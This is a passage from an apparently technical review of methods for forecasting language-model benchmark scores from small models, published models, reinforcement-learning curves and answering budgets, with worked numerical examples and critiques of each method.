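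- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence every token. At each step, it adds H times the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's own scores.

They then fit one law to the results of all the small models at all hint levels:

score = max(F, B + (A − B) / (1 + e^(−(b₁ × log₁₀ C + b₂ × H + b₃))))

F is a floor for models that cannot do the task, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-shaped curve. Help and compute are interchangeable in this law, because raising H by one has the same effect as raising log₁₀ C by b₂/b₁. The next table uses invented values, with b₁ = 2, b₂ = 8, b₃ = −47, no floor, and limits of 0% and 100%.

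| Compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 73% |
| 10^21 | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 95% | 99.9% |

Here, half a unit of help has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. A forecaster can estimate this equivalence from the hinted scores in the first two rows, then use it to calculate the 27% in the last row without having seen a small model solve the original questions reliably.

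The longest extrapolations used Delphi and GSM8K. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the worked solution in its prompt. The law, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, predicted the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. Across nine choices of models to include, the forecasts from hinted scores were off by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at most.

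That accuracy depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models so that every compute budget below 10^23 FLOP had three random seeds. With only the original seed at each budget, the average error was 10.2 points. Using three seeds triples the compute a ladder needs, but the ladder would still take less than 0.5% of the target run's compute at an extrapolation factor of 1,000, with budgets a factor of three apart and one model size at each.

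The team also tested masking and truncation on post-trained Qwen and Gemma models, using AIME and part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. Across these families and Delphi, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary curve.

The ordinary curve is a weak baseline, however, because it is almost unconstrained when all the fitted scores are near zero. On AIME, it missed the largest Qwen2.5 model's score by 88 points, while predicting zero would have missed by 12 and the hinted forecast missed by 3. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were much too low over long extrapolations, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were much too high. The published forecasts average the two, so some of their accuracy comes from errors that happened to cancel.

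The main comparison leaves out families in which every model, including the largest, scores zero on the original benchmark. Van Adrichem and colleagues call prediction trivial in those cases, but a developer does not know in advance that the target run will score zero. Leaving out these families also makes it harder to judge how often the method would predict an ability that does not appear. The comparison excludes families in which every model already scores above zero as well, where hints are less necessary.

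All three hints normally require worked solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the team had frontier models write solutions and then remove the final answers, and kept only the questions for which this produced a correct solution. For an ability that no model has yet, human experts would have to write the solutions. Logit mixing also needs a teacher that divides text into the same tokens. When the researchers used a model from the same family as the teacher, the forecasts were poor.

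### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how a model predicts the tokens of an expert's solution, without having it generate an answer. The model processes the solution once, and at each token the researchers record statistics such as the model's uncertainty and whether the expert's next token was among its five most likely. They combine ten such statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare words more weight, to produce 80 proxy metrics.

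*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* tests how well these metrics rank 18 models from different families on six hard reasoning benchmarks. The rank correlation with actual scores was 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.81 for a weighted combination, compared with 0.36 for the loss on web text. To choose the weights, the researchers needed the scores of some of the models on four other benchmarks.

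They also forecast scores within a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. For each benchmark, they chose the proxy metric that extrapolated best within the early part of the run and fitted a curve from that metric to accuracy. They used the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, which is about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the proxy metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, the proxy forecast was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exact.

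This test does not cover scores near zero, because its ten benchmarks are standard multiple-choice tests and the curves require accuracy that already varies with training. On the harder reasoning benchmarks, the paper extrapolates the proxy metrics but not the scores. It also does not test whether the same curves hold across model sizes. Proxy metrics are therefore useful for choosing between models or datasets when all the small models fail, but there is no evidence yet that they can predict when larger models will start to succeed.

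### What must carry over to the real test

| Method | Assumption | Largest tested extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling until success | The trend in very small success rates continues | 2.5 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning | The threshold moves smoothly as the number of examples shrinks to almost none | About 4 times |
| Hints | Help and compute are interchangeable at a constant rate | About 5,600 times |
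| Proxy metrics | Models that predict an expert's solution well can also solve the task | 18 times, within one training run |

Sampling requires the weakest assumption because the test does not change. But pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, can rank models differently than average accuracy does. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the two rankings for seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on their part of Humanity's Last Exam. Agreement between the rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.62 with five attempts to 0.05 with fifty. On AIME, the two rankings agreed fully up to fifty attempts.

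Fine-tuning requires more assumptions because it changes the model. Snell and colleagues do not know whether it brings out an ability the model already had or speeds up the learning of a new one. They also warn that it may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills.

Hints help only if they reveal differences between models that all fail the original test. Suppose we give a model the final answer with probability H. A model that scores s without hints then scores H + (1 − H) × s. Every model that scores zero without hints therefore scores H with them, so the hinted results add no new information about the target run. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove this for any hint whose effect depends only on the unhinted score.

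Partial solutions separate such models, but not always by the skill that matters. A small model may be able to finish a calculation when the prompt contains the plan, but unable to find the plan on its own. Its hinted score would then rise quickly with H, and the forecast could be too optimistic. Proxy metrics have a similar weakness, because following an expert's argument is easier than producing one. *Before They Can Solve* reduces this problem for coding agents by replaying a successful attempt until just before its decisive step, so that the model has to take that step and complete the task itself.

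If the largest small model scores just above zero, the forecaster can partly check these assumptions by leaving that model out of the fit and predicting its unhinted score. If every small model still scores zero, this check isn't possible, and the forecaster has to rely on how well the method worked for earlier models on a similar benchmark.

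## Forecasting from models that others have trained

Independent researchers and safety institutes often can't afford to train even a small ladder of models. They can instead fit an observational scaling law to the hundreds of published models that already have scores on the same benchmarks.

The difficulty is that developers usually publish only three to five sizes of a model, and different developers get very different results from the same compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by assuming that all models share a few underlying abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. Their method has four steps:

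1. Make a table of models and their scores on standard benchmarks. Theirs covers 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
2. Summarise the table by principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it measures general ability. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.
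3. Within each family, relate each ability S to compute by S = θ × log C + ν, where θ and ν belong to that family.
4. Fit one S-shaped curve from the abilities to the target benchmark, using all families together: score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b))).

The paper expresses the weighted sum in step 4 as the compute that a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need for the same predicted score, which makes the sum easier to read. On a BIG-Bench word-unscrambling task, the fitted curve predicts scores of 11% at 10^23 FLOP of Llama 2 compute, 47% at 10^24 and 87% at 10^25.

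General ability rises much faster with compute in some model families than in others. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 in Llama 2, but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. According to the fitted lines, an OPT model would need roughly 70 times the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model to match it. The lines fit closely in every family shown, but Llama 2 has only three models, and a straight line fits most sets of three steadily rising points fairly well.

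### Tests on tasks called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that, because too many of the smaller models already had close to perfect scores. They also left GSM8K out of the ability measures because it involves arithmetic.

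The table converts their results on the larger models into typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points.

| Task | Curve from compute alone | Curve from shared abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

A steep S-shaped curve looks like a jump when it is plotted with only five models spread over several orders of magnitude, but with dozens of models, many scores fall between the bottom and the top of the curve. This is good evidence that scores on these four tasks rise smoothly when plotted against general ability, though an error of 10 points is still large.

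The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. It reports that the predictions held up.

However, this method predicts one of a model's scores from its other scores, so the model must already be trained. To place Llama 3.1-405B on the curve, the researchers needed its scores on the standard benchmarks, which the compute-only curve in the table did not use. A developer planning a new run would first have to predict the model's abilities, using step 3 and smaller models from the same family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws don't apply directly to decisions about pretraining.

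The method can predict a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheaper ones, even when the model's compute is not public. The researchers held out the best models on two agent benchmarks and predicted their results using weaker models and ordinary benchmark scores. The typical error was 1.5 points for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and about 6 points for GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

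Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component largely reflects model size rather than a distinct ability. This matters less for forecasting, because Ruan and colleagues deliberately use the component as a substitute for scale. A more serious objection is that principal components explain as much variation as possible in the existing benchmark scores, including measurement error, so they generalize less well to new benchmarks. Kearns predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately with a statistical model in which size influences abilities and each score is a noisy measurement of those abilities.

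### Forecasting a larger model before it exists

The simplest observational forecast ignores model families. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted a single S-shaped curve from compute to score for all models. To adjust for models trained on far more text than is optimal, he replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. For example, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^21 FLOP. By the corrected formula, a better-proportioned model would reach the same loss with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a quarter as much.

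According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict average performance on BIG-Bench but not performance on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues found the same pattern among models trained with a single recipe. Individual tasks should be even harder to predict across model families, because one developer's training text may contain a lot of material relevant to a task and another's very little. Some of these differences cancel out in an average over many tasks.

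A forecaster can do better with one small model from the family in question. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, model each shared skill as

skill = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N × log D

The three β constants are the same for every family, and only α, the family's efficiency, differs. A single model is enough to estimate α.

Suppose a typical 1-billion-parameter model scores 30% on a benchmark and a typical 70-billion-parameter model scores 70%. If a new family's 1-billion-parameter model scores 40%, it is 0.44 units ahead of the typical one on the scale that the S-shaped curve converts into scores. Adding 0.44 to the typical 70-billion-parameter model's value on that scale raises the forecast for the new family's model of that size from 70% to 78%.

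Polo and colleagues tested this method on 12 benchmarks and models from 30 families, giving it only the smallest model of each test family. Its errors were often lower than those of the alternatives, including a compute-only curve like Owen's. On some benchmarks, a version without the family term did about as well. Polo and colleagues also predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B without using that model's scores, then used those predicted skills to predict its HumanEval score, with what they call decent accuracy. The tests by Ruan and colleagues did not include the first step, predicting a model's skills without its scores.

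The assumption that all model families share the same β constants is questionable, since general ability rose four times as fast with compute in Llama 2 as in OPT. The formula's last term may explain part of this gap, because it lets the benefit of extra parameters depend on the amount of training text. But forecasters cannot tell from a new family's smallest model whether the family improves unusually fast or slowly with size.

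Another approach predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, without information about size or compute. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, borrow a technique that online shops use to recommend products. They collected scores for 72 models on 29 tasks, with 44% of the entries missing. Their basic method gives every model and every task a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a model's numbers by a task's and adding up the results reproduces the known scores. The same calculation then fills the gaps. When they ranked models by predicted score, the exact rank was right 45% of the time in their own table, but only 10% of the time on the public leaderboard HELM with half the scores hidden. The method helps in deciding which tests to run on an existing model. A planned model has no scores, so a forecaster would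 need a version that also takes in facts such as model size.

### The best score that a compute budget allows

The methods above predict what a typical model will score. A safety team may care more about the highest score anyone could get from a given amount of compute, including through later training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate that maximum from about 5,000 models with existing results and 2,000 they tested themselves.

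For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the models at every level of pretraining compute. The fit penalises a point of score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a point below it, which pushes the curve up to about that level. They chose 98% instead of the maximum because every family contains outliers. The table shows the estimates for 10^24 FLOP.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
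|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

To check whether such curves stay valid, the team divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and tested each curve on models from the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

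This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a curve drawn far above every model would have 100% of them below it, which also counts as an error of only two points. The fitting penalty is more informative because it grows when the curve is too high. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the penalty on newer models was 21% lower for the S-shaped curve than for a flat line that ignored compute, so taking compute into account helps somewhat. The tests covered only levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so they show how well the curves hold over time but not whether they predict the performance of larger models.

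Mathematics was the main exception. More of the newer models than expected beat the curve for MATH Level 5, and this continued among models released up to March 2026, mostly those trained with a lot of compute. In a separate fit based on size and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by the data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The 53.9% in the table comes from models of different ages, so it is probably too low for a new model.

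Developers can use these curves to judge whether a target is realistic with current methods. The curves are unsuitable for forecasting a single run, because about 98% of models at a given level of compute scored below the curve.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

Published models often come with versions saved during training, which show how scores change as training proceeds. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to continue these curves of scores without assuming that they follow a particular formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from the *DataDecide* collection, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 training runs, with models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

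For a new run, the network receives the scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text. These separate probabilities preserve information that an average loss discards. Given the first 20% of a run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves that map loss to accuracy were off by 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss instead of a forecast.

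However, the comparison is not entirely fair to the S-shaped curves, because they were fitted to other runs and did not use the early scores of the run being predicted. A version of the network that saw only those early scores achieved about 90% of the improvement, and the token probabilities added the rest. Much of the network's advantage may therefore come from knowing how well the run has started. The simplest baseline in the paper is a task's average score in the training data. The run's own latest score would be a harder baseline to beat.

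The network handled unfamiliar models better than the S-shaped curves did. Compared with familiar recipes, the curves' error was about four times as large on the Pythia family, which includes models of up to 12 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It is one of the few methods with tested uncertainty estimates. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curves.

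A developer must complete a fifth of the target run before using this method, so it can only help decide whether to continue the run. Hu, Pan and colleagues tested only multiple-choice tasks, so it is unclear how well the network would forecast performance on tasks that require the model to write answers or code.

### Problems with published data

Unlike the models in a ladder, published models differ in their training text, architecture and later training. Newer models also tend to have more compute and better methods. A curve fitted across families may therefore overstate the effect of compute by including gains that came from better data. If a developer then increases compute without improving the data, the model will do worse than the curve predicts.

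Studies also report different scores for the same model on the same task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that these scores typically differ by up to 10 percentage points because the studies use different prompts, model versions and numbers of questions. A forecaster who combines numbers from several company reports may be fitting these differences. It is safer to use a leaderboard that tests every model in the same way, or to rerun the tests.

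Benchmark questions can also leak into the training text. If the leaked benchmark is the one being forecast, the model will beat its forecast without being more capable. If it is one of the benchmarks used to measure general ability, the model will look more capable than it is, and forecasts for other tasks will be too high.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for leaks of test problems into training data by comparing models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems. Every model was newer than MATH-500, but some were older than the 2025 AIME competition and could not have trained on its problems. If leaks were inflating AIME scores, the models newer than the competition should do better on AIME relative to their MATH-500 scores. They did slightly better, but with 90 models the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). The test can't rule out small leaks, or leaks that inflated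 both scores equally.

### Frontier models of unknown compute

The training compute of most of the strongest models is no longer public. Outsiders can try to estimate it, but errors in the estimate can change the forecast considerably. On the word-unscrambling curve, tripling a model's equivalent compute would raise a forecast of 50% to 72%, and cutting it to a third would lower the forecast to 28%.

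Once a frontier model is available, a forecaster can predict its score on an expensive new test without knowing its training compute. The forecaster measures the model's general ability with cheaper benchmarks and applies a curve fitted to earlier models, as Ruan and colleagues did for GPT-4. But the cheaper benchmarks must be difficult for the model. Pimpale and colleagues point out that the first principal component of benchmark scores stops rising once models reach the top of every benchmark it includes. For 2026 models, this rules out most of the eight benchmarks in the original table.

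Before a model is available, outsiders can extrapolate by release date. Pimpale and colleagues compared this with extrapolation by compute on six benchmarks, using 38 models. They repeatedly fitted curves to older models and predicted the performance of the best newer ones. In some forecasts, they predicted the benchmark score directly. In others, they first predicted either the first principal component or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical errors in percentage points.

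| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate forecasts started from the date, probably because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. But there are few frontier models to test on, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts would be a year or more ahead.

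The team then used dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In February 2025, it published a forecast for January 2026 of 54% for models with a simple set of tools and 87% for the best available setup. The 33-point gap between the two setups is far larger than the typical errors in the table. The team expected the forecast to be too low because it left out the effect of letting models reason for longer before they answer.

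A broad index, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one number, so no single test dominates. Extrapolating the index by date predicts the score of the best model that any developer will have released by then, rather than the score of a particular planned run, provided that spending keeps growing and methods keep improving at their recent rates.

Suppose the best score on an index has risen by 15 points a year. If a developer doubles the compute for its next model, a forecast based on release date stays the same. If the developer delays the finished model's release by six months, the forecast rises by 7.5 points, although the model has not changed. If every company stopped increasing its compute, the forecast would keep rising until enough new results had flattened the trend.

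A developer with a ladder should therefore base the forecast of its own model on the ladder and use the trend by date for comparison. If the ladder predicts a score well below the trend for the planned release date, the forecast may still be accurate, but competitors will probably have better models by then.

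## Allowing for post-training and for compute spent at answering time

Developers can use a ladder of small models to forecast what a larger model will score when pretraining ends, but they rarely release that model without post-training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests and answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers to problems, a program or another model grades them, and training makes the better answers more likely. The finished model may also reason for thousands of tokens, try a question several times or use software tools. Any of these can change a score by more than the error of the best pretraining forecasts, which is a few points.

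### Practice for the test

Some preparation for benchmarks already happens during pretraining, when developers add instruction data or question templates to the training text, or choose the data mixture by its benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from a leak because the model is trained on the kind of question in the test without seeing the test questions.

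They compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

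To test this explanation, they recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same material. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, and fine-tuning both groups removed the lead. The gap also depended on the question format. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the test compared the probabilities of the answer texts, but they were 11 to 12 points ahead when the prompt listed the options. On MMLU, the gap disappeared when the prompt did not list the options. Practice with multiple choice explains this better than leaked questions, which would probably have helped in both formats.

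Such practice also changes how much compute models need before their scores jump. The next table gives the compute at which the older models' MMLU scores began to rise after different amounts of fine-tuning.

| Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

The jump appeared at a twenty-third of the original compute on the same metric. There was still a sharp rise under the Brier score, which agrees with Du and colleagues. At least part of the MMLU jump therefore reflects when models learn to answer this type of question, rather than when they learn the subjects. A threshold measured on one model family may be far too high for a family trained more on such questions.

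After 64,000 examples, a straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. These percentages measure fit to existing models, not extrapolation error. Snell and colleagues used the same kind of shift to predict thresholds in larger models.

### Equal preparation for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. The average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If there are no ties, this means two typical benchmarks order 88% of model pairs the same way after fine-tuning, up from 76%.

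The most useful result for a forecaster is that perplexity before fine-tuning predicted how models without instruction tuning ranked on the benchmarks afterwards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a forecast of pretraining loss may be a better guide to what a model can achieve after suitable training than to its first benchmark scores.

However, ranking models correctly is easier than predicting their scores. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and only two of the benchmarks required written answers. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved abnormally, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They recommend ordinary testing for models that people will use as released, since each has had the preparation its developer chose rather than the same preparation as the others.

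### When longer pretraining hurts

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that more pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect it calls "catastrophic overtraining" and demonstrates in models of several sizes and architectures. Longer pretraining makes later changes to the model's parameters more damaging. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining, and limiting how far fine-tuning can change the parameters may not prevent this damage.

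This is a problem for the usual forecast because the loss law predicts that extra text always helps. Developers who train small models on hundreds of tokens per parameter are most at risk. The paper doesn't establish how the optimiser, the data and the training objective affect the damage, so a forecaster can't calculate when it will begin. A forecaster can test for it by fine-tuning saved versions from different points in one long training run of a small model and checking whether the later versions still perform better.

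### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now takes enough compute to need forecasts of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the share of attempts that succeed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the success rate when that training starts. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute under the same recipe and data. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and the researchers treat it as a measure of efficiency.

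The table shows two invented recipes that both start at 30%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 2 and C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one processor). The second has a ceiling of 70%, with B = 1.5 and C_mid = 6,000.

| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36% | 33% |
| 4,000 | 54% | 44% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 54% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 69% |

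A developer who compared the recipes at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They combined the best design choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, fitted the curve to results from its first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict performance over the next 50,000. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to 16,000 GPU-hours of results and predicted performance up to 45,000. The later results closely followed both curves.

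These extrapolation factors, 2 and 2.8, are small compared with those of some pretraining forecasts, which are in the hundreds. Such a test is also easy to pass once a curve has nearly flattened. The second invented recipe gains only one point between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, so a forecast of no change would also look accurate.

The fitted ceiling varied by about two points in either direction across three repetitions of ScaleRL, so a small difference between two fitted ceilings means little. Details of the recipe can change the ceiling by more. In an early version, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%, although the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. A forecast of the released model made before the developer has settled the recipe should allow for errors of about nine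 points.

### What short runs leave open

The ceiling is hard to estimate early. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Take two curves with B = 1 that start at 30%. One has a ceiling of 50% and its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 70% and its midpoint at 20,000. At 2,000 GPU-hours they give 33.3% and 33.6%. At 100,000 they give 48% and 63%.

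For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating a ceiling. It uses a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Such a line fits the early part of an S-shaped curve but would eventually exceed 100%.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested both formulas on two training runs of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. It fitted the formulas to the results up to step 200, then compared their predictions with the results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Up to step 200 the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable, and the early fit did not show which would predict the later results better. After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while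 the run that also included programming problems levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

Their tests also covered benchmarks unlike the training problems. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to held-out problems from the training collection, and Cheng and colleagues say that *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. In the newer tests, extrapolations worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning. When a Qwen and a Gemma model were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. A curve for one skill may therefore be of little use for predicting a model's other benchmark results.

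### From pretraining to the final score

All of these curves start from a finished pretrained model. A developer who has not yet trained one also needs to know how pretraining affects the later gains. Shen and colleagues studied this in chess, where they had enough compute to repeat the whole process. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles in which every move had to be correct.

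Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more moves also improved faster, with a slope that grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning changed with the budget, rising from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

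The team found a similar pattern in one language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Longer pretraining could help up to some point and do harm beyond it, so this result is consistent with the evidence on overtraining. But chess has a vocabulary of 81 tokens and an exact check on every move, so the law's constants will not carry over to ordinary language models. One language model is also too few to show that the law itself carries over.

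Some developers add a stage called midtraining, in which they continue training on more specialised text. The ordinary ladder method still applies to this stage. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits a power law with a floor to the final loss on mathematical text, separately for each combination of data mixture and learning rate, so a forecaster who changes either one needs a new curve.

### The answering budget

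A finished model's benchmark score depends on how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 14 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^12 FLOP for an answer of 300 tokens. Making 1,024 attempts of 32,768 tokens each takes about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, over 100,000 times as much.

Post-training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt at each item but lower it when it gets many attempts and only one has to succeed. Suppose a model solves half the items in a benchmark 40% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first half 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its score with one attempt rises from about 20% to 40%, but its score with 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100% to 50%.

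Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern in real models, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the pretrained Qwen model rarely solved, the score with one attempt instead rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the score with 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. A law for repeated attempts that was fitted to pretrained models therefore needs refitting after post-training.

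The researchers also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after training on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies in 16 answers to the same question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the pretrained model's 16 answers. Some of these strategies may have been too rare in the pretrained model to show up in only 16 answers.

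Forecasters can treat the length of reasoning as another input to a scaling law. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) does this for the error rate on a mathematics competition and reports accurate extrapolations to longer reasoning. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) accounts for the length of the prompt. It multiplies one factor that rises with training compute by another that rises with prompt length. If the first factor is 0.6 and the second is 0.5, the predicted score is 30%, and lengthening the prompt cannot raise it above 60%. A third factor cuts the score sharply when the prompt is longer than the model can handle.

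They fitted this law to 12 versions of Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, using prompts with up to 511 solved examples. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had about five times the compute of the largest model in the fit, the forecasts were off by 0.2 to 3.1 points on three kinds of task. For a small Gemma 2 model, which is from another family, they were off by 6 to 26 points.

### Forecasts for agents

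The conditions are harder to fix when a model uses tools. An agent takes many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes, so its score also depends on the software around the model. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three agent benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity) and RE-Bench (AI research). They chose difficult tasks whose solutions are easy to check. For RE-Bench they had scores from only eight frontier models, which is very little data for fitting a trend.

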